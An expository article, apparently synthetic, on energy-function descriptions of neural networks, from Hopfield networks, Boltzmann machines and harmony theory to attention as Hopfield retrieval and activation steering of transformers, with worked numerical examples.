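# Energy landscape descriptions of transformer inference and their use for steering

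## Energy functions and transformer inference: the background

An energy function assigns one number to every state of a system, and by convention lower numbers mark the preferred states. The idea comes from physics, and since the 1980s machine learning researchers have used it to describe networks that recover memories, satisfy constraints or score candidate answers. More recently they have applied it to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Energy functions are useful because, if a system always moves to lower energy, anyone who knows its energy function can work out where it will settle, and can change where it settles by changing the function. Whether a transformer always moves to lower energy depends on which part of it one examines and which energy function one uses.

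### Descent, attractors and basins

A small ball sits at (2, 1) in a bowl whose height above the point (x, y) is E(x, y) = x² + 2y², so its height is 6. The gradient of E is the vector of its partial derivatives, (2x, 4y), and points in the direction of steepest climb. A ball without momentum moves the opposite way. Gradient descent imitates this in finite steps, each of which subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the current position. At (2, 1) the gradient is (4, 4), and a step size of 0.1 leads to (1.6, 0.6), at height 3.28. The next step leads to (1.28, 0.36), at height 1.90. If E is an energy instead of a height, a sequence of updates that each lower it is called a descent.

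Steps that are too large can raise the energy. With a step size of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the first step lowers the energy to 4.08, but the second raises it to 7.69 because the point overshoots the minimum by more each time. Transformer layers also take finite steps, so they can overshoot and raise the energy too.

The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, meaning a state (or a repeating cycle of states) to which nearby states move. Its basin is the set of starting states that end there, which for this bowl is the whole plane. A landscape such as E(x, y) = (x² − 1)² + y² has two hollows, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a ridge along the line x = 0. A slow ball ends in the right-hand hollow if it starts at (0.1, 3) and in the left-hand one if it starts at (−0.1, 3). John Hopfield's 1982 network stores memories at the bottoms of such hollows and recalls them by rolling downhill, as Quanta Magazine's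 *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) puts it.

A real ball has momentum, so it can lose energy without moving straight downhill. Let q be the ball's position in a one-dimensional bowl of height q²/2, v its velocity and α the friction coefficient. The total energy, q²/2 + v²/2, changes at the rate −αv², so it never rises. But the ball does not follow the path of steepest descent on this energy. Released at rest from q = 1, it starts to gain speed before its position changes, whereas steepest descent would reduce q at once. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises along a system's motion, whether or not the motion follows its gradient. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* uses the ball with friction as an example.

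Lyapunov functions are weaker than gradients but still useful. By the stability theorem that *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) restates, if such a function has its minimum at a resting point, then motion that starts close by stays close by. If the function is also strict, falling everywhere except at the resting point, nearby motion converges there. The total energy of the ball is not strict, since it stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing. (The ball comes to rest all the same, but the proof needs a further argument.)

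### What temperature does

An energy can also define probabilities. The Boltzmann distribution gives state x the probability p(x) = exp(−βE(x)) / Z, where β is the inverse temperature and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−βE) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the lowest-energy states. For two states with energies 0 and 1, the lower-energy state has probability 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.993 at β = 5.

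Adding a constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the normalising constant Z absorbs it. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that many sampling methods need only differences of energy, so they do not require Z, which is usually impractical to compute. They also distinguish between minimising an energy, which returns a single best state, and sampling from it, which returns states in proportion to their probability. Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method, is gradient descent with random noise added at every step, so it will sometimes move to a higher-energy state even when it is working correctly.

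Conversely, any distribution that gives every state a positive probability has an energy, −log p(x), so the existence of an energy in this sense is trivial.

### A test for gradient fields

Often we know a system's rule of motion and want to know whether it follows from an energy. If a velocity with components f(x, y) and g(x, y) points straight downhill on some energy E everywhere, it is a gradient field, with f = −∂E/∂x and g = −∂E/∂y. Then ∂f/∂y must equal ∂g/∂x, because both are minus the mixed second derivative of E, and the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. With more variables, the same holds for every pair, so the velocity's matrix of partial derivatives must be symmetric. Conversely, on a region without holes, symmetry guarantees that an energy exists.

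The rule f = −2x − y, g = −x − 2y has an energy, x² + xy + y², because the cross-derivatives ∂f/∂y and ∂g/∂x are both −1. The rotation f = −y, g = x has no energy that falls as the point moves, because its cross-derivatives are −1 and 1. The rotation carries each point around a circle and back to its start, so an energy that fell all the way around would need two different values at the same point, which is impossible.

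All this assumes ordinary Euclidean distance. The direction of steepest descent is the one that loses the most height per unit of distance, so it depends on how distance is measured. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, give the example of a mountaineer who plans a route at right angles to the contour lines on a sheared map. The route is steepest on the map but not on the mountain. In general, distance is defined by a metric, a symmetric positive-definite matrix G that may vary from place to place, and the direction of steepest descent is −G⁻¹ times the vector of partial derivatives.

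A rule can therefore fail the symmetry test and still be a gradient in another metric. For example, the rule f = −2x − y, g = −2x − 4y fails because its cross-derivatives are −1 and −2, but it is steepest descent on x² + xy + y² if a displacement in y counts for half as much as one in x in squared distance. Other rules can't be made gradients this way but still have a Lyapunov function. The inward spiral f = −x − y, g = x − y fails the test, and no metric that is smooth at the centre makes it a gradient there, but x² + y² falls along every path until the point reaches the centre.

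The energy need not be unique. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (Mangesius and Delvenne, 2014) studies networks in which each node drifts towards the values of its neighbours. When the links are symmetric and distance is Euclidean, the motion is steepest descent on the squared differences between neighbours. Under a different metric, the same motion is steepest descent on the squared distances from the common average.

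A metric on n variables takes n(n + 1)/2 functions to specify, or about 8.4 million for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Surace and colleagues conclude that a gradient theory loses predictive power unless data or some principle fixes the metric, because so many motions are steepest descent in some metric. They were writing about theories of the brain, but their argument is purely mathematical and also applies to transformers.

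### A transformer in one pass

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In the notation of *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026), three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what to look for, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is the content to pass on. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials,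 which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights form a Boltzmann distribution over tokens, with minus the score as the energy. The output for token i is the weighted average of the values.

A layer runs several such heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds their combined output to the hidden state. An MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, also adds its output to the hidden state. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to control their size. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero, so that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

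*Thinking into the Future* (2026) explains that after the last layer, an un-embedding matrix converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, usually by sampling, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special end marker. Hidden states thus change from layer to layer by a fixed calculation, while the text grows token by token, usually with some randomness. Anyone who claims that "the model descends an energy" has to specify which of these two processes they mean.

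### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes it in general as replacing the activations h at a chosen layer with altered activations h′, which the later layers then process. The simplest alteration is h′ = h + cv, where v is a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction, and c sets the strength.

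Such vectors are often computed by subtraction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) steers between two languages using the difference between their average activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia documents. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports tests on three models and four families of steering task in which changing the text and token position from which activations were collected, with the intervention held fixed, substantially changed the success rate. The best signals came from states in which the model was about to produce the behaviour, and text that already contained the behaviour was a less reliable source.

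### Four things called energy

The literature on transformers uses "energy" for functions of four different objects.

One type of energy function is defined over the attention weights of a single head, which vary while the hidden states stay fixed. Bethencourt de León and Holm show that the softmax weights are the unique minimum of a free energy, which is expected energy minus temperature times entropy.

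An energy over token states is a function of the hidden states. *YuriiFormer* (2026) presents an attention layer as a gradient step on an interaction energy between tokens, though the gradient depends on a suitable metric. Learned matrices also modify the gradient before it becomes the layer's update. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats both attention and the MLP as steps that lower a suitably defined energy. Other researchers start from an energy and build the network to match it. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes one such model, NRGPT, in which the gradients of two energies supply the attention and MLP steps.

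The sequence energy of a text is minus the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text, up to a constant, so it is a sum over tokens. For example, a two-token text whose tokens had probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has energy 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) work out the correspondence between next-token models and energies over complete responses. They use the opposite sign for energy and call it a reward, so higher is better.

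The fourth kind of energy function is learned by a separate network. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) train a small network on a language model's hidden states to give high energy to states from responses that refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one, and low energy to states from appropriate responses. Steering then moves the hidden state h one gradient step down this activation energy, h′ = h − η∇E(h), where η is the step size. The change therefore depends on the hidden state, unlike the change from a fixed steering vector.

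A low value of one of these energies implies nothing about the others. For example, softmax minimizes the free energy of every attention row whatever text the model generates, even text to which the model assigns a very low probability.

### What a useful description must deliver

Energy functions are easy to find, so finding one is not enough to make it useful. Dai and Du describe image generators, word embeddings, reinforcement learning and much else as energy-based models. This common language is helpful and suggests new algorithms, but because the form fits nearly everything, the fact that a particular system fits it is not evidence about that system.

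An energy description of transformer inference is more informative when it specifies in advance the energy, the states it applies to and, if it claims that inference follows a gradient, the metric. Otherwise, one can describe almost any motion that settles down as gradient descent by choosing a suitable metric afterwards.

The quantity should then yield a falsifiable prediction, such as that the energy falls from each layer to the next on prompts that were not used to construct it. Such a prediction could fail in practice. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, points out that an energy typically requires symmetric interactions or a carefully constrained architecture, that transformers meet neither condition, and that there is no reason to expect a generic feed-forward network to follow the gradient of an energy.

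For steering, deliberately lowering the energy must also change the model's behaviour in the way the description predicts. When the energy is a learned function of activations, its separation of good states from bad ones in the training data is no evidence that it can steer, because it was trained to separate them. A proper test uses new prompts and compares the results with those of a plain steering vector.

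A model can be steered through its activations even if it has no energy function. In one demonstration in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, the researchers pushed the first activation of a reply to a harmless question into the region typical of refusals. The model refused, and the activations of the following tokens stayed in that region. This is good evidence for something like a basin, but not yet for an energy function, because, as Pham argues, basins can arise in networks that have none.

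## Harmony theory and constraint satisfaction before transformers

For several neural networks of the 1980s, researchers could write down an energy function and prove that the network lowered it. They used these networks to recall memories, reason about circuits and model grammar. The networks are far simpler than transformers, but they show what a complete energy description offers and requires.

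### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, describes a network of N units, each either on (1) or off (0). The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to unit i from unit j. Units update one at a time, in random order. The updating unit adds up the weights from all the units that are on. It switches on if this total is above a threshold, normally zero, and off if it is below. (At exactly the threshold, let it keep its value.) With Vᵢ for the value of unit i, the energy is

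E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ, so that each pair appears twice.

Suppose that the weights are symmetric, so that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and that no unit feeds itself. When unit i changes by ΔVᵢ, only the terms that contain Vᵢ change. Each pair appears twice with the same weight, which cancels the ½, so the energy changes by

ΔE = −ΔVᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ.

The sum on the right is the total that unit i compares with its threshold of zero. The total is positive if the unit switched on (ΔVᵢ = 1) and negative if it switched off (ΔVᵢ = −1), so the energy falls in both cases. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the energy can't fall forever, and the network eventually stops in a state where switching any single unit would not lower the energy.

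The proof also works for units with values +1 and −1, written sᵢ, which make small examples easier. For example, suppose three guests all dislike one another and a host has to seat them at two tables, so at least one pair has to sit together. Let sᵢ be +1 if guest i sits at the first table and −1 at the second. The weights are −3 between guests 1 and 2, −2 between 1 and 3, and −1 between 2 and 3, so the energy is 3s₁s₂ + 2s₁s₃ + s₂s₃.

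If all three guests start at the first table, the energy is 6. Guest 3 has a total of −2 − 1 = −3 and moves, which lowers the energy to 0. Guest 2 now has a total of −3 + 1 = −2 and also moves, which lowers the energy to −4. No further move lowers it. Guests 2 and 3, who dislike each other least, share a table, so the final arrangement violates only the weakest constraint and satisfies the other two.

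To store memories, Hopfield chose the weights so that the desired patterns would be energy minima. For each pattern, he added 1 to the weight between two units if their values matched and subtracted 1 if they differed. A network of N units could hold about 0.15N random patterns before errors became severe. In tests with 30 units and five stored patterns, when the starting state differed from a stored pattern in at most five units, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time.

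The landscape also had minima that did not match any stored pattern. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its reverse (the rule also stores each pattern with every unit flipped). Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Patterns that were too similar interfered with each other. In a network of 100 units, two patterns that differed in only ten places often merged into a single minimum. So even with a known energy and guaranteed descent, a designer may not know every state the network can settle into.

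### Why symmetry matters

In a network of two units with values +1 or −1 and weights w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1, unit 1 always takes the current value of unit 2, and unit 2 always takes the opposite of unit 1's value. If the units update in turn from (+1, +1), starting with unit 2, the network moves through (+1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, +1), returns to (+1, +1), and repeats this cycle forever. As with the rotation in the previous section, no energy function can decrease at every step of such a cycle. Hopfield's formula gives zero for all four states because the two weights cancel.

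The proof also depends on its conditions on self-connections and update order. A single unit with a weight of −1 to itself reverses its value at every update. Simultaneous updates can also keep a network from settling. If two units have a symmetric weight of 1 and start at (+1, −1), each takes the other's old value at every step, and they swap forever. A transformer layer updates all its tokens at once, so symmetry alone would not guarantee that it lowers an energy of this kind.

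A network without symmetric weights may still settle, even though its energy is no longer guaranteed to fall. Hopfield simulated 30-unit networks with random weights that differed in the two directions between units. All 50 runs of one such network ended in one of two or three states. Most end states in these simulations were stable, though some networks fell into short cycles or wandered within a small group of similar states. He explained this by splitting each change in energy into a part that is always negative and a random part that averages zero, so the network behaves roughly like a symmetric one at a temperature above zero. He concluded that the network could serve as a memory with or without symmetry.

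### Boltzmann machines

A Hopfield network stops at the first minimum it reaches. This suits memory retrieval, where the nearest minimum is usually the right one, but it is a weakness when a problem has one best answer. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) addresses this by adding noise. In a Boltzmann machine, each unit represents a hypothesis and each symmetric weight represents a weak constraint, which a solution may violate, though doing so raises the network's energy.

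Let ΔE now be the energy with a unit off minus the energy with it on. The unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where T = 1/β is the temperature. A network that runs long enough at a fixed temperature visits its states according to the Boltzmann distribution, whatever state it started from.

At a low temperature, the network favours the best states most strongly but can take very long to escape from a poor minimum. Annealing addresses this by starting at a high temperature and cooling gradually, so that the network first finds a good region and then a good state within it. Ackley and colleagues acknowledge that annealing will fail when the best solution is a deep, narrow and isolated minimum.

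Symmetric weights can express one-way constraints such as "if A, then B" when combined with biases. Ackley and colleagues do this by subtracting two points if A is true and adding two points if A and B are both true, so only A without B loses points overall. The subtraction is a bias, a constant input to A's unit, and the addition is an ordinary symmetric weight between A and B.

The Boltzmann machine can also learn its weights from examples. Its visible units hold the data, and its hidden units can represent regularities in the data. The learning rule compares how often two units are on together when the data fix the visible units with how often they are on together when the network runs freely. It raises the weight between them if the first frequency is higher and lowers it if the second is. The rule is simple because the log-probability of a state is linear in its energy, up to a constant,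 and the energy is linear in the weights. However, learning was very slow, and it meant that designers still had the formula for the energy but no longer chose what each hidden unit stood for.

### Harmony theory

In *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (1986), Paul Smolensky warned that networks with arbitrary connections might compute in ways "completely inscrutable to the theorist". He therefore proposed a more restricted design with two layers. The lower layer contains features, which describe a situation and have the value +1 or −1. The upper layer contains knowledge atoms, each of which records a small pattern of features that tend to occur together. An atom is either active (1) or inactive (0).

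The task is completion: given some of the features, fill in the rest. Smolensky measured how well a state fits together by its harmony, which is minus energy. Each atom contributes

σa(r·k/|k| − κ),

and the harmony H is the sum of these contributions. Here σ is the atom's strength, a is its activation, and r is the list of current feature values. The atom's pattern k has an entry of +1 or −1 for each feature it specifies and 0 for the others, and |k| is the number of features it specifies. The fraction r·k/|k| is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete mismatch. The constant κ sets how good a match must be before activating the atom raises the harmony.

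If an atom of strength 1 specifies three features and κ = 0.5, activating it adds 0.5 to the harmony when all three match. If one doesn't match, r·k is 2 − 1 = 1, so activating the atom changes the harmony by 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17.

Smolensky also explained why probability should depend exponentially on harmony. If a network consists of two unconnected parts, their harmonies add, and the probabilities of their states multiply because the parts are independent. The only continuous functions that turn addition into multiplication are exponentials, so the probability of a state with harmony H must be proportional to exp(H/T) for some temperature T. Only the ratio H/T matters, so a value of T is meaningful only relative to the scale of H.

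Smolensky called the machine that does this search harmonium. It holds the given features fixed and updates the other units at random, with a bias toward higher harmony, while the temperature falls. Connections run only between the layers, so units in the same layer don't affect one another's inputs. All the atoms can therefore update at once, followed by all the free features, without the swapping problem described above. If the cooling is slow enough, the probability of ending in a state of maximum harmony approaches one.

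Smolensky's main example, developed with Mary Riley and Peter DeMarzo, was a circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. The task was to work out how the current and the voltage across each resistor change when the second resistance rises while the first resistance and the battery voltage stay the same. Each of the circuit's seven quantities can go up, go down or stay the same, and two features encode each quantity, for a total of 14. Smolensky made a knowledge atom for each combination of changes that a circuit law allows, 65 in all. For example, one atom records that current and voltage can both fall while resistance rises, but no atom has current and resistance rising while voltage falls, because Ohm's law rules that out.

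The correct answer is that total resistance goes up, current goes down, and voltage falls across the first resistor and rises across the second. The network found this answer in 28 of 30 runs as the temperature fell from 4.0 to 0.25. Smolensky proved that the correct answer has the highest harmony once κ is high enough to require perfect matches, as it was at the end of each run, so the two failures came from the search, not the harmony function.

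All the unknown features updated throughout, but they stopped fluctuating in a consistent order. Total resistance and current settled first, almost together, then the voltage across the first resistor, then the voltage across the second. Someone solving the equations step by step would reach the answers in the same order, although nobody had programmed that order. The method also worked on contradictory questions, because the highest-harmony state is then one that violates as few laws as possible.

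### The rooms model

Smolensky took his atoms directly from the circuit laws. Everyday knowledge has no such laws, so Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues estimated their constraints from descriptions of rooms in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter from the same 1986 work. They asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and to say which of 40 descriptors, such as "oven", "sofa" or "very small", applied to each. This gave 80 descriptions, 16 for each type of room.

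Each descriptor became a unit, and the weight between two units was

wᵢⱼ = ln[p(both) p(neither) / (p(only i) p(only j))],

where p is the frequency among the descriptions. For example, if two descriptors are both present in 40% of rooms, both absent in 40%, and each present alone in 10%, the weight is ln(0.16/0.01) = 2.8. The formula gives zero for independent descriptors and a negative weight for descriptors that tend to exclude each other. It is symmetric, so Hopfield's proof applies. (Rumelhart and colleagues call minus the energy "goodness of fit", so their network climbs where Hopfield's descends.)

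They clamped one or two descriptors (fixed them on) and let the others settle. With "oven" clamped, the network added a sink, refrigerator, toaster, cupboard and coffeepot, and made the room small. The network's 40 units have about a trillion possible states, but with a single descriptor clamped it settled into only five, one for each type of room. With "bed" and "sofa" both clamped, it produced a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. No unit stood for "kitchen" or "bedroom", and these concepts existed only as groups of descriptors that supported one another.

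This demonstration shows that a few fixed values can determine a whole pattern when the weights connect them to the rest of it. It was not a test of human memory. Rumelhart and colleagues say that they did not design it as a formal experiment and that they modified the data slightly to emphasise certain points.

Their other example models the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. Eight units support each interpretation, and the two groups inhibit each other. With weak input to all 16 units, the network almost always settled on one complete interpretation. With strong input, it occasionally settled on an impossible cube with two front faces, because the input was strong enough relative to the weights to keep incompatible units on together.

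### Weighted and ranked constraints in grammar

Linguists had usually written grammars as rules that a well-formed sentence must never break. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990), in *Harmonic Grammar*, replaced these with soft rules. Breaking a soft rule lowers a sentence's harmony by a certain amount, and sentences with higher harmony are more acceptable. They applied this to French intransitive verbs, which fall into two classes with different grammatical behaviour. Their model matched the acceptability judgements for all but two of 760 sentence types. They set the penalties by fitting the model to data, so this result is better evidence of how well soft rules can describe the judgements than of how well they predict new ones.

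They also relied less on the dynamics than Hopfield or Smolensky had. They assumed, as an idealisation, that an underlying neural network finds the state of highest harmony, and then worked directly with the harmonies of linguistic structures. Their harmony function described only the network's final state, and no longer each step towards it.

*Optimality Theory* (Prince and Smolensky, 1993) removed the numerical weights from the constraints and ranked them instead. All languages share the same constraints but rank them differently, and a higher-ranked constraint takes absolute priority over all those below it. For example, English ranks the requirement that sentences have subjects above the requirement that every word contribute to the meaning, so English speakers say "it rains". Italian has the opposite ranking, so Italians say "piove" ("rains"). *A Comparison of Lexicographic and Linear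 Numeric Optimization Using Violation Difference Ratios* (Tesar, 2007) describes this as lexicographic optimisation, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are equal.

Weighting constraints and ranking them often give the same result. Prince and Smolensky, in *Optimality* (1997), consider an invented word, "batak", and two constraints: syllables should not end in a consonant, and speakers should not drop sounds. The word becomes "bata" if the first constraint ranks higher and stays "batak" if the second does. Giving the higher-ranked constraint a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1 would lead to the same choices, because dropping one consonant repairs one syllable. Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, shows that the two systems agree whenever violations trade off one for one.

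Weighted and ranked constraints can favor different forms when one violation of a strong constraint avoids several violations of weaker ones. Suppose constraint A has a weight of 3, and constraints B and C each have a weight of 2. A form that violates only A has a harmony of −3 and beats a form that violates both B and C, which has −4. But it loses to a form that violates only B, which has −2. If the constraints are ranked with A on top, the form that violates A loses both times. Linguists call the weighted result a gang effect because B and C together outweigh A, though neither does alone.

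Prince and Smolensky preferred ranking constraints to weighting them because they expected numerical trade-offs to allow patterns that no human language has. Pater replies that they gave no examples of such patterns arising from weights alone, and that a weighted grammar may also need a different set of constraints, so neither theory is automatically more restrictive. Experiments by Breiss support weights, because people learning artificial languages consistently treated violations as adding up. *Constraint Conjunction versus Grounded Constraint Subhierarchies in Optimality Theory* recounts that Smolensky later proposed an exception to strict ranking, in which two constraints gain extra force when a form violates both.

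Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if they are far enough apart. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the strongest constraint always wins as long as no form violates either of the others more than nine times. If there is no limit on the number of violations, an energy that adds up finite penalties can't make a rule absolute, because enough small violations will outweigh a large one.

### Four ways to control a network

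Researchers could control the networks of the 1980s by clamping units, adjusting biases, changing the temperature, or changing the weights between units. The first three methods count as steering because they leave those weights unchanged.

| Handle | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Which states the network can reach | Fixing "oven" on produces a kitchen |
| Bias | The energy of every state in which a given unit is on | Extra input to one interpretation of the Necker cube makes it the only major peak in goodness |
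| Weights | Which combinations of units have low energy | Hopfield's storage rule turns chosen patterns into minima |
| Temperature | How strongly the network favours low energy | Cooling lets the circuit network settle on an answer |

Each of these controls worked because the designer knew the energy function and the network's dynamics followed it. Hopfield's proof still holds when some units are clamped, because it considers one update at a time and does not require every unit to update. Biases and weights appear both in the energy and in the total that a unit compares with its threshold, so changing either one alters the landscape and the dynamics together. Temperature does not change the energies, and the Boltzmann distribution gives its effect on the probability of each state.

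A two-unit example shows what is lost without this match. If the units have a symmetric weight of 1, the states (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) both have an energy of −1. Adding a bias of 0.5 to unit 1 changes these energies to −1.5 and −0.5, so at a temperature of 1 the first state should be 2.7 times as probable as the second, as it is in a Boltzmann machine. When the same bias is added to the pair with weights of 1 and −1, Hopfield's formula, with the bias included, gives an energy of −0.5s₁, which is lower when unit 1 is +1. But the bias is too weak to change any update, so the pair keeps cycling and unit 1 still spends half its time at −1.

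## Attention as one step of memory retrieval

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers changed the energy function of Hopfield networks, which raised their capacity far above the original 0.15N random patterns for N units. The update rule for the last of these new energy functions has the same formula as attention. This is the closest formal link between transformers and energy functions, but it covers only one step of one attention head.

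### From quadratic to exponential energies

If x₁, x₂, … are the stored patterns and s is the current state, all with entries of +1 and −1, Hopfield's storage rule gives the energy, up to a constant,

E = −½ Σⱼ (xⱼ·s)².

The dot product xⱼ·s is the overlap between a pattern and the state. It is N for a perfect match and typically about √N in size for an unrelated random pattern.

*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) traced the low capacity to how slowly this energy falls as the state approaches a pattern. It replaced the square with a higher power n, so that E = −Σⱼ (xⱼ·s)ⁿ, which gives large overlaps more influence. With 100 units, a perfect match has an overlap of 100 and an unrelated pattern has one of about 10. The matching pattern's term is about 100 times as large as an unrelated one when n = 2, and 1,000 times as large when n = 3.

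To estimate the capacity, they started the network in a stored pattern and flipped one unit. The pattern's own term changes by about 2nNⁿ⁻¹, which favours flipping the unit back. The other patterns' terms change at random in either direction, and with K patterns their combined change is typically proportional to √(KNⁿ⁻¹). The pattern stays stable as long as its own term outweighs this noise, so K can grow in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹. This calculation treats the noise as Gaussian, but *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) proves the same growth rate for a closely related network.

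Krotov and Hopfield's smallest example stores the "exclusive or" function, whose output is +1 exactly when its two inputs differ. The network has three units, two for the inputs and one for the output, and stores the four correct combinations. With n = 2, all eight states have the same energy, so energy doesn't distinguish correct combinations from incorrect ones. With n = 3, the four correct states have an energy of −24 and the other four have +24, so the network can store more patterns than it has units.

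Demircigil and colleagues then replaced the power with an exponential, E = −Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·s). The values in the table come from applying the formulas for error-free storage to a network of 100 units, although these formulas strictly hold only for large N.

| Contribution of a pattern with overlap m | Random patterns stored | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| −m² (Hopfield, up to a factor) | N/(2 ln N) | 11 |
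| −m³ | N²/(6 ln N) | 360 |
| −m⁴ | N³/(30 ln N) | 7,200 |
| −exp(m) | about 2^(N/2) | 10¹⁵ |

The exponential network can also repair errors, at a cost in capacity. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the units start out wrong. Demircigil and colleagues proved that updating each unit once almost certainly restores the pattern in a large network, provided that it stores at most about exp(αN) patterns, where α is below ½I(1 − 2ρ) and

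I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

For 100 units, this bound allows about 100 million patterns if ten units start out wrong, and only about 700 if 25 do. When the network stores the full 10¹⁵ patterns, they are stable but their basins have shrunk to almost nothing. Lucibello and Mézard (2024), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, later calculated exact retrieval thresholds for networks of this type.

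The extra capacity comes from having more connections, each of which holds as much information as before. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) shows that such networks are equivalent to ones with ordinary pairwise connections and additional hidden neurons. Attention also needs more storage to hold more memories, since it keeps a separate key for every token.

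### The continuous energy and its update

The hidden states of a transformer contain real numbers, not just +1 and −1. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, therefore adapted the exponential energy to continuous vectors. They took the logarithm of its sum and added a quadratic term that stops the state from growing without limit. Without constants, their energy is

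E(s) = ½ s·s − (1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·s).

The second term, log-sum-exp, acts as a smooth maximum. When β is large, it is close to the largest of the overlaps xⱼ·s.

To derive the update, first differentiate the log-sum-exp term. The derivative of log Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·s) is the sum of β exp(β xⱼ·s) xⱼ, divided by the sum of the exponentials. The factor β cancels the 1/β in front, which leaves an average of the patterns weighted by the softmax of β times their overlaps. If the columns of a matrix X are the patterns, this average is X softmax(βXᵀs). The gradient of the whole energy is therefore

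∇E(s) = s − X softmax(βXᵀs).

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts this from s. The old state cancels, and the update is

new state = X softmax(βXᵀs).

Despite its size, this step never raises the energy. Minus log-sum-exp is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent plane at the current state s. Replacing it with that plane in the energy gives an upper bound that equals the energy at s. The bound is quadratic, with its minimum at m = X softmax(βXᵀs). Moving from s to m lowers the bound by ½|m − s|², so the energy falls by at least as much. Ramsauer and colleagues used this method, called the concave-convex procedure, to prove that repeated updates make the energy converge to its value at a stationary point, which may be a local minimum or a saddle point.

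To get attention from the Hopfield update, let s be a token's query, let the columns of X be the keys, and set β to 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. The entries of βXᵀs are then the attention scores, and their softmax gives the attention weights. The Hopfield update uses these weights to average the keys, but attention averages the values. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore multiplied the result of the update by a value matrix, which turns the average of the keys into an average of the values.

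### One pattern or the average

Let the stored patterns be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query (0.8, 0.2). At β = 4, the scores are 3.2 and 0.8, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.917 and 0.083. The new state is therefore (0.917, 0.083). The next two updates give (0.966, 0.034) and (0.976, 0.024), and the state settles at about (0.979, 0.021), close to the first pattern. The energy falls from −0.482 at the query to −0.502 after one step and −0.505 at the end.

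At β = 1, the same query moves to (0.646, 0.354), then (0.572, 0.428), then (0.536, 0.464), and eventually converges to (0.5, 0.5). This is the average of the two patterns, so it doesn't show which one the query resembled.

Let g be the difference between the two entries of the state, which starts at 0.6. Each update replaces g with tanh(βg/2). For small g this is approximately βg/2, so a small difference shrinks if β is below 2 and grows if β is above 2. Above 2, the average is still a fixed point, but it is now a saddle with the two minima on either side. At exactly 2, the state still drifts to the average, but so slowly that it is only at about (0.56, 0.44) after 100 updates.

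The threshold of 2 applies to patterns of length 1. Doubling the length of the patterns and the query multiplies every overlap by four, so the threshold falls to 0.5. A transformer with a fixed β can therefore sharpen its attention by learning longer keys and queries. (Some guidance methods for steering also make use of this energy.)

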